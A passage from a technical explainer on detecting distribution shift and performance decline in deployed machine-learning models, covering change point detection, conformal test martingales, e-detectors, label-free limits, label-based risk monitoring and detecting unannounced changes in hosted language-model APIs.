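| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |

PSI raised a false alarm every day with batches of 50 and on 29 days with batches of 100, but on none with batches of 300 or more. MMD missed every shift, probably because 13 of the 14 features had not changed and dominated the similarity measure. Singh used the default kernel, and MMD might have detected the larger shifts with a better one. The false-alarm counts are probably lower than they would be in deployment, because real batches also differ between weekdays and weekends.

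The Bonferroni correction, a common remedy for repeated testing, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh writes that it substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results for KS, MMD and LSDD list identical counts with and without it at all ten batch sizes. The uncorrected counts also look too low. One test a day at the 5% level should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 of 30 days, but MMD averaged about 0.2, which is what the corrected level of 0.7% would produce. (That level should itself be 0.36%, which is 5% divided by 14 tests.) The runs labelled uncorrected may therefore have used the correction too. The study is good evidence against using PSI on small batches, but it doesn't show how much the correction helps.

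### Testing every possible split

A change point model removes the need to choose a window length. After each new value, it splits the stream at every possible point, compares the values before and after each split, and keeps the split with the largest difference. If that difference exceeds a threshold, it raises an alarm and estimates that the change happened at that split. Olteanu and colleagues describe this approach as comparing one model of the whole series with two models, one for each side of the split. They warn that a wrong split mixes old and new data, which biases one of the two models.

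The comparison can use any two-sample test. Student's t-test checks for a change in the mean. The Cramér-von Mises test, like KS, checks for any change in the distribution, but it adds up the squared gaps between the two cumulative distributions instead of taking the largest gap.

The threshold rises over time because a longer stream has more possible splits, which makes a large difference more likely to arise by chance. The method sets the threshold so that the probability of a false alarm at each step, given none so far, stays constant. The average run length is then one divided by that probability. The method does not require a reference sample, but putting the nominal record at the start of the stream helps. Otherwise, if the model was already unreliable when monitoring began, there may be no change to detect.

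Ackerman and colleagues tested this method on streams of prediction confidence alone. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with one digit left out, so it misclassified every image of that digit. Each stream had 1,000 confidence values on familiar digits, followed by 1,000 from a period when the unseen digit also appeared. In some streams the unseen digit suddenly made up 25%, 50% or 100% of the images, and in others it arrived gradually or disappeared after 300 images. They ran 50 streams for each combination of scenario and omitted digit, using eight different omitted digits.

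With a target of 5%, the Cramér-von Mises version raised a false alarm before the change in about 5% of streams, which corresponds to an average run length of about 20,000 values. The t-test version did so in about 10%. Two simpler methods that repeated ordinary t-tests had far higher false-alarm rates, and one raised a false alarm in almost every stream. The change point models rarely missed the new digit in most scenarios, but they missed it more often when it made up only a quarter of the images, or when it made up half of them but soon disappeared.

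Ackerman and colleagues also found that the classifier was sometimes more confident on the unseen digit than on familiar ones. The Cramér-von Mises test can detect this too, because it is sensitive to both increases and decreases in confidence. After an alarm, their system showed the user up to ten images for which the classifier's confidence was in a range that had become more common since the change. In many scenarios, at least 60% of these images showed the unseen digit on average, so the user would quickly see the problem. Adding an unseen class is a severe test, though, because every prediction on it is wrong.

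Testing every split also takes more computation as the stream grows. After 10,000 values, each new value requires testing about 10,000 splits. Averaging values into batches or discarding the oldest part of the stream reduces the number of splits to test.

### The probability that a change has just happened

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, compute a probability for every possible run length r, the number of values since the last change. The operator has to supply the hazard H, the chance of a change at any given step. For a model that changes about once in 1,000 cases, H is 0.001. For each new value, the algorithm takes four steps:

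1. For each run length r, it computes the probability density π of the new value, given the last r values.
2. It multiplies the probability of r by π and by 1 − H. This gives the weight of run length r + 1, meaning no change.
3. It multiplies the probability of each r by π and by H, and adds up the results. This gives the weight of run length 0, meaning that the next value starts a new run.
4. It divides all the weights by their total so that they add up to 1.

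Suppose the classifier's confidence has long had a mean of 0.92 and a standard deviation of 0.04, and H is 0.001. The operator assumes that a change would leave the standard deviation the same but could move the mean anywhere between 0.5 and 1. Three values of 0.80 now arrive:

| Value | Density without a change | Density if a new run began with the first 0.80 | Probability of a recent change |
|---|---|---|---|
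| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 | 2% |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 7.1 | 54% |
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 8.1 | 99% |

The density in the third column rises because the algorithm estimates the new mean from the values since the change. The user has to choose a family of distributions in advance but doesn't have to specify the new mean. A bad choice of family can cause false alarms. For example, the single value of 0.58 in the earlier series would push the probability of a change close to 100%, because a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.04 almost never produces it. A distribution with heavier tails would make the algorithm less sensitive to isolated anomalies.

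Adams and MacKay applied the method to measurements taken while drilling a well, and the drops in run length matched the visible jumps in the data. The computation needed for each new value grows with the length of the stream, but discarding run lengths with negligible probability, such as those whose probabilities total less than 0.0001, keeps it manageable.

This method is most useful to an operator who wants the probability of a change and an estimate of when it began. It doesn't guarantee a false-alarm rate, because its probabilities depend on the assumed hazard and distributions being accurate. The operator can still set the alarm threshold by running the algorithm on long stretches of nominal data and counting the alarms.

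### Betting that something has changed

Test martingales provide a guarantee without requiring a family of distributions. They use conformal p-values, which *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) computes by ranking each new anomaly score among all the scores so far, breaking ties at random. If the cases are exchangeable, each p-value is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the p-values are independent, unlike those from a fixed calibration set.

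An imaginary bettor starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by f(p) after each case. The bet is fair if f is never negative and averages 1 when p is uniform. One such bet is

f(p) = 0.5 × p^(−0.5)

It multiplies the stake by 5 if p is 0.01, leaves it unchanged if p is 0.25, and halves it if p is 1. Three p-values of 0.01 in a row turn a stake of 1 into 5 × 5 × 5 = 125.

If nothing has changed, no sequence of fair bets can raise the expected stake above 1. Suppose the bettor stops on reaching 100. The chance of getting there, multiplied by 100, can't be more than 1, so the chance is at most 1%. This is Ville's inequality:

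P(the stake ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

The limit applies to the whole life of the monitor, however often the operator checks the stake. If the monitor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 100, its chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 1%.

The guarantee holds for any fair bet, but a poor bet detects changes slowly. Vovk divides the stake among all bets of the form κp^(κ−1), with κ between 0 and 1, so that some of it is on a good bet. On a collection of 9,298 handwritten digits whose distribution changes along the way, this mixture grew a stake of 1 to 2.2 × 10¹⁰. A more elaborate version, which could switch bets and skip rounds, reached 4.7 × 10¹⁸. When Vovk shuffled the digits, which removed the change, the elaborate version ended at 0.014. The anomaly score in this test used the true labels, but the betting works the same way with a score that doesn't use them.

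*Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) acknowledges the random tie-breaking as a possible disadvantage of the method. If many scores are identical, as when a language model nearly always rates its confidence at 100, two monitors with the same data could raise alarms at different times.

### Why a long quiet period delays the alarm

The bettor usually loses money while nothing changes. With the bet above, p is greater than 0.25 three-quarters of the time, and each such case shrinks the stake. The average change in its natural logarithm is

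ln 0.5 + 0.5 = −0.193

After 1,000 cases with no shift, the stake is typically around 10⁻⁸⁴. Reaching 100 would then take about 123 p-values of 0.01 instead of three. The real delay could be longer, because the changed cases join the comparison set and gradually start to look normal. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) reports this effect in some tests, where the stake stopped growing after a while.

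Restarting the bet solves the problem. The Shiryaev-Roberts version adds a fresh stake of 1 before every case:

Rₙ = f(pₙ) × (Rₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from R₀ = 0

Three p-values of 0.01 in a row raise R from 0 to 5, then 30, then 155, and six raise it above 10,000, however long the quiet period before them was. The CUSUM version replaces Rₙ₋₁ + 1 with max(Rₙ₋₁, 1).

By case n the bettor has put in n units, and because the bets are fair, the expected value of R is n. If the monitor raises an alarm when R reaches 10,000, the bettor has on average put in at least 10,000 units by then, so the average run length is at least 10,000 cases. The operator gets faster detection after a long quiet period but gives up the limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

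Vovk and colleagues compared the three versions on wine data. They trained models on white wines, ran the monitor on 1,000 more white wines, and then switched to red. The thresholds were 100 for the single stake, 10,000 for the CUSUM version and 1,000,000 for Shiryaev-Roberts. With the distance to the nearest training example as the score, which needs no labels, the median detection delays were 29, 29 and 27 wines. Restarts made little difference because the period before the switch was short and the bets were cautious, with a third of the money initially not bet.

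The choice of score mattered far more. When the score was the absolute error of one of the models, the median delays ranged from 562 to 721 wines. The nearest-example distance also reacts to unfamiliar inputs that the model handles well.

Detection also takes longer when the new distribution is unknown. Consider the earlier drop in average confidence from 0.92 to 0.90, with an average run length of 10,000. A CUSUM designed for this drop gains 0.125 per case on a log scale, so the simple formula from the last section, ln γ / I, gives a delay of 74 cases. With p-values that are small when confidence is low, the bet 0.5 × p^(−0.5) gains only about 0.071 per case, which gives a delay of about 130 cases.

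Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, show that this gap can disappear as γ grows. Their method learns the anomaly score from the data and restarts a mixture of bets at every case. Its delay approaches ln γ / I, even though it starts with no knowledge of either distribution. They also show that older restarted versions that divide the stake among several bets don't restore the original division when they restart. The boldest bets lose nearly all their money during a quiet period, and the delay can then grow with the square root of γ instead of its logarithm. The optimality result requires independent cases. It also requires a long period before the change, so an operator should feed the nominal record into the monitor first.

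### Streams that are not exchangeable

Correlation between successive cases can also make the stake grow. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos found that for time-correlated inputs, such as a car's camera images, the martingale keeps growing even when the images match the training data. Koutsoukos proposes betting only on a short sliding window of recent images, but acknowledges that the p-values might still not be independent and uniform, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the false-alarm rate. As with the CUSUM, using one score per episode or conversation is safer.

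Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a more general method that doesn't require exchangeability. An e-detector is a non-negative quantity M, computed from the stream, that satisfies

E[M at the time of stopping] ≤ E[number of cases before stopping]

for every stopping rule when nothing has changed. If the alarm goes off when M reaches γ, the left side is at least γ, and so is the average run length. The Shiryaev-Roberts sum is one example.

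An operator who worries only about falling confidence can build an e-detector for it. Suppose confidence is always between 0 and 1, and its expected value in normal operation, given everything seen so far, is at least 0.90. The operator can then use the factor

L = 1 + 5 × (0.90 − x)

in place of f(p). It is never negative, and its expected value is at most 1 in normal operation. A confidence of 0.95 gives 0.75, and a confidence of 0.80 gives 1.5. If every value after a change were 0.80, the Shiryaev-Roberts sum would rise from zero to more than 1,000 in 15 cases. The values need not be independent, normally distributed or even identically distributed. However, the expected value must stay above 0.90 during ordinary bad patches too, so the operator should choose a limit well below the usual average.

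Shin and colleagues demonstrated the idea on the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They tracked the difference between the team's score and its opponent's in each game, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 points. With an average run length of at least 1,000 games, their detector flagged an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James returned to the team.

### Choosing a guarantee

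The methods control false alarms in different ways. The table shows what each guarantee means for a monitor that checks once a day while nothing changes:

| Guarantee | Meaning over a year | Typical method |
|---|---|---|
| 5% error per test | About 18 false alarms on average | KS or MMD test on a recent window |
| 1% error over all time | At most a 1% chance of any false alarm, however long it runs | Test martingale with a single stake |
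| Average run length of at least 365 days | About one false alarm or fewer on average | Change point model, restarted martingale or e-detector |

Bhattacharyya and Ramdas explain that a detector with a finite average run length will certainly raise a false alarm eventually, so it cannot also keep the chance of ever raising one below 100%. They also warn that an average can hide early alarms. If half of all streams raised an alarm almost immediately and the other half ran for 20,000 cases, the average would still be about 10,000. Their restarted detectors also limit the chance of a false alarm in the first m cases to m/γ, or 10% for 1,000 cases when γ is 10,000.

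The bettor can keep the all-time guarantee while adding fresh stakes over time, as long as the stakes shrink so that they never total more than 1. The delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, instead of in proportion to it as with a single stake. In one simulation by Bhattacharyya and Ramdas, this reduced the median delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest.

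A guaranteed average run length suits most monitors that run for years, because their operators can tolerate an occasional false alarm. All-time control makes more sense when an alarm triggers a disruptive response, such as taking a medical model out of service. A window test is good enough for a single planned comparison, such as between the weeks before and after a software update. An operator can also use an e-detector to raise the alarm and then run a change point model on the stored stream to estimate when the change began.

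### Adapting to mild changes in the inputs

An ordinary conformal martingale can raise an alarm over a harmless change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If its patients become younger, its predictions may stay as accurate or improve, because young patients are well represented in the training data and their risk is easier to predict. But the model may fail if patients become much older than those in the training data, or if a new microbe is especially dangerous to children.

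WATCH runs two martingales. One is computed from the inputs alone, using their distance to familiar examples, and the main one is computed from the model's prediction errors. When the input martingale grows large, WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new inputs from old ones, uses it to estimate how much more common each kind of input has become, and weights the calibration cases accordingly. If young patients are now three times as common, each young patient in the calibration set counts three times as much. After a mild shift in the inputs, the weighted p-values are roughly uniform again and the main martingale stays low. If the new inputs are too unfamiliar for the weighting to work, both martingales grow. If only the main one grows, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

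Prinster and colleagues introduced a harmless shift into medical spending data after 500 of 3,000 cases. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. The ordinary martingale raised an alarm, but WATCH did not. In tests with brightened images, WATCH did not raise an alarm for mild changes, but it did when the brightening was severe and affected 70% of the images.

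When the relationship between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took an average of 116 to 190 cases to raise an alarm, depending on the data set. A method that directly tracked the error rate of the prediction intervals, under the same 1% all-time limit on false alarms, took 537 to 803. The ordinary martingale was about as fast as WATCH, so the weighting avoided unnecessary alarms without slowing the detection of this change.

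Prinster and colleagues later corrected their theory, which had omitted the condition that each new case may depend on which cases came before it, but not on their order. The correction did not affect the experiments. A robot's sensor stream would violate the condition because each reading depends mostly on the last one.

The main martingale also needs the true outcomes, because it is computed from prediction errors. Without those outcomes, the operator has only the input martingale, which can grow just as fast when patients become younger as when they become older.

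## Telling a harmful shift from a harmless one

An alarm on a metric stream shows that the metric has changed, but not that the model has become less accurate, since inputs can change a lot without affecting accuracy. Accuracy can also collapse while the inputs and the model's confidence stay the same.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) illustrates a harmless shift with two classes of points on a plane, centred on (−2, 0) and (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The share of points in the right-hand class falls from 70% to 30%. This moves the average horizontal position from 0.8 to −0.8, so a test on the inputs would raise an alarm within a few dozen cases. But a classifier that divides the plane halfway between the centres is wrong on 2.3% of cases both before and after the shift. If its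 confidence depends only on the distance from the dividing line, the distribution of confidence values doesn't change either, because the classes are mirror images of each other. *Monitoring Model Deterioration with Explainable Uncertainty Estimation via Non-parametric Bootstrap* (Mougan and Nielsen, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which a feature that is pure noise shifts without making the model worse.

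The opposite error, missing a harmful shift, is more dangerous. Suppose an online shop's chatbot has learned that customers can return goods within 30 days. The shop cuts the period to 14 days, and nobody updates the chatbot. Customers ask the same questions as before, and the chatbot still answers "30 days" with the same confidence, but the answer is now wrong.

### What no label-free monitor can detect

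No choice of metric solves the chatbot problem. A label-free monitor computes its alarm from the inputs X₁ to Xₜ, the model, and perhaps some random numbers U, for example when it resamples answers:

alarm = h(X₁, …, Xₜ, U)

The correct answers don't appear in this formula. If they change while the model and the distribution of the inputs stay the same, everything on the right-hand side keeps its distribution, and so does the alarm. Therefore

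P(alarm after the change) = P(alarm if nothing had changed)

If the correct labels for some inputs change but the distribution of inputs doesn't, a monitor that uses only the inputs and the models is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. A monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever detecting the change, however much data it collects, even if the model's error rate rises from 5% to 95%. This limit applies to monitors based on entropy, feature distances, reconstruction error or disagreement within an ensemble, because all of these are computed from the inputs and the models alone.

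A monitor can overcome this limit only with information about the correct answers. A second language model that looks up the shop's current returns policy provides such information, and so does a count of customer complaints, though both give imperfect labels.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) calls a change in the inputs alone "virtual drift" and a change in the correct answers alone "real drift". It states that a monitor without labels can detect only virtual drift or a mixture of the two. Even in a mixture, the monitor reacts only to the change in the inputs. Suppose a bank's loan applicants become younger. They might repay as the model predicts, or they might default far more often. The applications would look the same either way, so a label-free monitor would be equally likely to raise an alarm. To tell harmful shifts from harmless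 ones, the monitor needs an assumption that connects the inputs to the model's errors.

### Assumptions that restore some power

The most common assumption is covariate shift, where the inputs may change but the correct answer to each input stays the same. Errors can then become more common only if the model receives more of the inputs it handles poorly, and a monitor can look for that change. The chatbot's case violates this assumption.

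Another is label shift, which means that the proportions of the classes may change but the inputs within each class stay the same. *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) uses it to detect changes without labels. A short calculation shows why it helps. Suppose a model sorts support tickets, and labelled nominal data show that it misses 40% of urgent tickets and wrongly marks 5% of ordinary ones as urgent. If π is the true share of urgent tickets, then

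share marked urgent = 0.60π + 0.05(1 − π)

error rate = 0.40π + 0.05(1 − π)

If the model marks 10.5% of tickets as urgent, π (the share of all tickets that are truly urgent) is 10% and the error rate is 8.5%. If it later marks 21.5%, π has risen to 30% and the error rate to 15.5%. The operator can estimate this increase in errors without labelling any new tickets.

Both assumptions can fail at once. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that a disease becomes more common during an epidemic, but mutations and partly effective vaccines may also change its symptoms. Without labels, the operator can't check whether either assumption holds.

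### Disagreement among models that fit the nominal data

As in an ensemble, models that fit the same training data about equally well often disagree on unfamiliar inputs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, use this in a monitor called D3M. It works in three steps:

1. The developer trains a classifier whose last layer is Bayesian, meaning that it produces a distribution over outputs instead of a single one. The monitor can therefore draw alternative predictions for any input.
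2. The monitor takes a batch of nominal cases, draws many complete sets of alternative predictions, and calculates how often each set differs from the classifier's normal predictions. It records the largest of these shares and repeats the process for many batches.
3. In operation, the monitor computes the same number for a batch of new cases. It raises an alarm if the result is above a high percentile of the nominal values, such as the 90th.

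The last two steps use no labels, and the monitor doesn't need to keep the training data. Nguyen and colleagues tested D3M on three shifts known to reduce accuracy, with a target false-positive rate of 10%. The table shows how often it detected them with batches of different sizes:

| Data | 10 cases | 20 cases | 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 25% | 69% |
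| New photographs of familiar objects (CIFAR-10.1) | 40% | 45% | 74% |
| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | 89% | 93% | 99% |

Detectron, an older method based on disagreement, had detection rates of 82%, 83% and 96% with 50 cases, but it has to retrain models during operation and needs the original training data. On heart disease, D3M's detection rate with 50 cases had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten training runs, so an operator who trains one monitor could end up with one much better or much worse than the average.

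All three shifts were harmful, so a detector that reacts to any change could score well on them. Nguyen and colleagues ran a fairer test with a model that used hospital records to predict whether patients would die within 14 days. When they trained the model on data from before 2018 and ran it on later half-years, its performance barely fell, and D3M raised few alarms compared with other methods. When they trained it on patients aged 18 to 52 and then added other age groups, its performance fell clearly, and D3M detected the shift about as well as the best alternatives. Operators want a detector that behaves this way, but the evidence that D3M does comes from a single data set.

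D3M's guarantees assume covariate shift. In the chatbot's case, the alternative models would disagree as often as before, so D3M would raise an alarm on about 10% of batches, the same rate as when nothing has changed.

Even under covariate shift, disagreement shows only that more than one answer is consistent with the data, so the deployed model may still be correct. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with very flexible models, most shifts count as harmful by their definition, because some well-fitting alternative will disagree on almost any new kind of input. They also prove that their method can't detect some harmful shifts. If the alternatives can disagree with the deployed model at least as much on nominal data as on new data, the detection rate stays close to the false-positive rate no matter how large the batch is. This is less likely when the deployed model is more accurate, because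 the alternatives then can't disagree with it as much on nominal data.

Mougan and Nielsen apply a similar idea to models that predict a number. They train copies of the model on resampled data and monitor the width of the resulting prediction intervals. To test the method, they sorted each data set by one feature, trained on the middle third and made predictions for the whole set. The interval widths followed the model's squared error more closely than statistical tests on the inputs or predictions did.

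### Predicting where the model makes mistakes

An operator with labelled nominal data can also train a second model, called an error estimator, to predict the first model's errors. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) uses the estimator only to separate cases with high errors from the rest, because its predictions of the size of the error are usually inaccurate.

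The estimator flags a case if its predicted error is above a threshold. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled nominal data to choose both the threshold and the definition of "high error", so that the estimator catches as many high errors as possible while fewer than 20% of the flagged cases have low errors.

Suppose the estimator flags 10 of every 100 nominal cases, and 8 of those 10 have high errors. In operation, it starts to flag 16 of every 100. If at most 2 of those 16 are flagged wrongly, at least 14 of every 100 cases now have high errors. The guarantee against false alarms depends on this assumption that wrongly flagged cases don't make up a larger share of all cases than they did under nominal conditions. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim that it always holds exactly, but they found only small violations in their tests.

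The version of the alarm used in their main experiments simplifies to

sₜ > s₀ + wₜ + 2wₙ + ε

where sₜ is the share of cases flagged so far in operation, s₀ is the flagged share in the nominal data, and ε is the increase the operator is willing to tolerate. The margins wₜ and wₙ allow for sampling error, and wₜ is valid however often the operator checks. This comparison doesn't use the true errors at all. The monitor is simply looking for a rise in the flagged share, so whether the rise means harm depends entirely on the assumption. A wave of unusual but easy cases could break it and cause a false alarm.

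Amoukou and colleagues tested the method on thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets: house prices, bicycle rentals, credit applications and health records. They removed groups from the training data, such as most cases with a high value of one feature, and gradually reintroduced them during operation. The estimators were poor, explaining at most 26% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the monitor detected 83% of harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. A monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected 67%, and 41% of its alarms were false. These figures count a shift as harmful if the same detector would have raised an alarm with the true errors, so they measure how much the method loses by not having labels.

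The results were weaker on natural shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained models on 2014 census data from individual US states to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and ran them on data from other states and years. 2% of the monitor's alarms were false, but it detected 48% of the harmful shifts. A monitor that tracked the average predicted error detected only 1% of them.

The estimator can learn only about weaknesses that appear in its labelled data. In a test on photographs of celebrities, the image classifier did badly on blond men, and the monitor quickly detected when they became more common. But the estimator had trained on a random sample that included blond men; without them, it would have had no examples of this weakness to learn from. The flagged share also stays the same if the correct answers change while the inputs do not.

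### Ignoring changes too small to matter

With enough data, a monitor can detect changes that make no practical difference. If confidence has a standard deviation of 0.10, a shift of 0.0003 in the average of a million cases is already three standard errors. Heinrichs (2023), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models*, therefore tests only for "relevant deviations", which are changes larger than a tolerance Δ that the operator chooses. The alarm condition is

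|m(t) − m₀| > Δ + margin

where m₀ is the baseline average and m(t) is a smoothed estimate of the metric at time t. The margin allows for correlation between successive values and for the repeated checks. The operator has to fix the length of the monitoring period in advance. The rule also reacts to improvements, since an unexplained improvement may be worth investigating.

In simulations where quality stayed at 90%, Heinrichs's main method raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of runs, while repeated uncorrected t-tests did so in about 80%.

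The tolerance solves a different problem from D3M or the error estimator. It removes alarms about tiny changes, but a large change in a label-free metric can still be harmless, so the operator also has to know how changes in the metric relate to changes in accuracy. Heinrichs tested the method on both accuracy and confidence, using classifiers that separated two overlapping groups of points. As the groups moved closer together, the best possible accuracy fell from 95% to 90%. In the models trained only once, the decline was more visible in accuracy than in confidence. A calculation for the ideal classifier of the original data shows the same pattern. Its accuracy falls by five points, but its average confidence falls only from 95% to about 92%. A monitor with a three-point tolerance on confidence would probably miss that loss of accuracy.

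A tolerance on confidence is therefore meaningful only if the operator has labelled data from a past or staged decline. A tolerance on accuracy is much easier to choose, but measuring accuracy requires labels.

### Monitoring the error rate with some labels

Podkopaev and Ramdas monitor the model's risk, which is its average loss. In the simplest case, the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate. Their monitor computes an upper confidence bound U₀ on the nominal risk and a lower confidence bound Lₜ on the average risk since monitoring began. It raises an alarm when

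Lₜ > U₀ + ε

The bound Lₜ is valid at all times simultaneously, so the operator can check after every label and still limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm. The guarantee requires independent cases and a loss with a known maximum, but it holds for any kind of shift. Labels can arrive late, and the operator needs them for only a random sample of cases. Labelling only the suspicious cases would make the error rate look too high.

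The nominal record needs labels too. A simple formula for the uncertainty in the nominal risk is

√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of labelled nominal cases and δ is the acceptable chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 cases and a δ of 5%, this adds 3.9 percentage points to the threshold. Podkopaev and Ramdas recommend tighter bounds that take advantage of the low variance of the loss when errors are rare.

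Averaging over all cases since the start makes the monitor slow to detect late changes. If the error rate is 10% for the first 1,000 labelled cases and 20% afterwards, the average takes another 1,000 cases to reach 15%. Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step, which gives a bound on the average run length instead. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) describes another change detector for this task, with a shorter expected delay for larger increases in risk.

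Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, monitor the current risk instead of the average since the start. They use a test martingale, the betting method from the previous section, but bet on the model's losses. After each labelled case, the monitor multiplies its stake by

1 + λ(z − ε)

where z is the loss, ε is now the highest acceptable risk and λ is the size of the bet. If ε is 10% and λ is 1, each error multiplies the stake by 1.9 and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.9. At an error rate of 10%, the average factor is exactly 1, so the bet is fair. At an error rate of 20%, the stake typically grows from 1 to 10 in about 52 labelled cases, and at 30% in about 19. An alarm at 10 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 10%.

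Timans and colleagues adjust λ to the data. They bet nothing while the recent average loss is at or below the limit, which protects the stake. The method doesn't require independent cases, but in their tests the monitor receives the correct label after every prediction.

In one test, a classifier trained on 11 years of satellite images predicted land use in images from the next five years. For each image, it gave a set of possible land uses that was supposed to contain the right one at least 90% of the time. The betting monitor had the shortest delays among the methods with a false-alarm guarantee. Comparing the average observed loss with the limit gave some false alarms. The error rate fell slightly in the second year before rising sharply, so an operator who checked only in that year would have been wrongly reassured.

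### Combining human labels with model-made ones

Human labels are expensive, but another model can label many cases cheaply. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine the two. Their estimate of the risk is

R = b + η(a − c)

where a is the average loss on a large set of cases according to model-made labels, b is the average loss on a small set according to human labels, and c is the average loss on that same small set according to model-made labels. The weight η controls how much the estimate relies on the model-made labels.

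Suppose the labelling model finds errors in 12% of 1,000 cases. On another 100 cases, it finds errors in 14%, while people find them in 20%. With η = 1, the estimated error rate is 20 + 12 − 14 = 18%. The labelling model misses some errors, but on average it does so to the same extent in both sets, so the bias cancels out. This works however bad the labelling model is, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the same is true of the false-alarm guarantee.

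A good labelling model does reduce the number of human labels needed. With the best η, the variance of the estimate is smaller than with human labels alone by a factor of

1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)

where ρ is the correlation between the losses according to human and model-made labels, n is the number of human labels and N is the number of cases with only model-made ones. With 15 model-made labels for each human one, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance by 46%, so the operator needs a little over half as many human labels. A correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 8%.

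Zhang and colleagues tested the method with one human label and 15 model-made labels per time step. An image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures, and its average risk passed the acceptable limit at step 600. The monitor that combined both kinds of label raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about 800 for a monitor with only the human labels. A monitor with no human labels never raised an alarm during the test. In a test on a small question-answering language model, the risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with about 530 for the monitor with only human labels. When GPT-4.1 made the labels, the combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 450.

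These gains are useful but modest, cutting the delay by about an eighth to a third. Unless stated otherwise, the tests allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would make every monitor slower. The clearest result is the difference between having a few human labels and having none.

If the shop's returns policy changes and the labelling model, like the deployed one, still uses the old 30-day limit, it finds no errors in either set. The human labels still show the errors, so the estimate correctly rises. In that case the operator gets no benefit from the model-made labels but isn't misled by them.

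### When to pay for labels

Label-free monitoring is enough between occasional checks if the correct answer to a given input stays the same over time, as in reading handwriting, and tests have shown that the metric changes when errors become more common. The operator should also be able to tolerate the harm an undetected decline could cause before the next check.

If the correct answers can change on their own, the operator should pay for a regular random sample of labels, even if the label-free monitor raises no alarms. Such changes can occur in questions about prices, laws and company policies, and in fraud detection, where criminals change their methods. The operator should also pay for these labels where errors are serious enough that waiting for the next check is unacceptable.

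The size of the sample depends on how small an increase in errors the operator needs to detect and how soon. These are rough figures for a betting monitor with at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm:

| Error rate rises from 10% to | Labelled cases needed | Time at 20 labels a day |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 380 | 19 days |
| 20% | 100 | 5 days |
| 30% | 30 | 1.5 days |

The figures assume the best bet for each increase and a stake that hasn't shrunk beforehand, so a real monitor would take somewhat longer to detect the increase. If a team can get only 20 labels a day and 19 days is too long to wait, model-made labels are worth adding, provided they agree well with human labels on a trial sample.

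A label-free alarm also justifies labeling about 200 random cases from after the estimated start of the shift, as when checking a new baseline. If errors are no more common than before, the shift was probably harmless.

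## Detecting unannounced changes in a hosted language model

An operator who rents a language model through an API, an interface to the provider's servers, doesn't control when the model changes. The model may change while users keep sending the same kinds of requests, in which case monitoring the inputs won't detect the change.

The provider may retrain the model or quantise its weights, storing them with fewer bits to save memory and computation. It may edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) mentions three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, the chatbot on X. The provider may also change the chips, the software that runs the model or the rules that assign requests to servers.

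Some of these changes are accidents. In August 2025, a bug at Anthropic began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* reports that it affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Two other bugs overlapped with this one, and Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting.

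### Fixed prompts and ordinary noise

An operator can look for unannounced model changes in live traffic. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) does this for a product that drafts clinical notes, using the drafts and the edits people make to them. But live traffic can change even when the model doesn't. If answers grow from 200 words to 230, the model may have changed, or users may be asking harder questions. Sending the same test prompts every hour rules out a change in the questions, and it requires no labels or user data.

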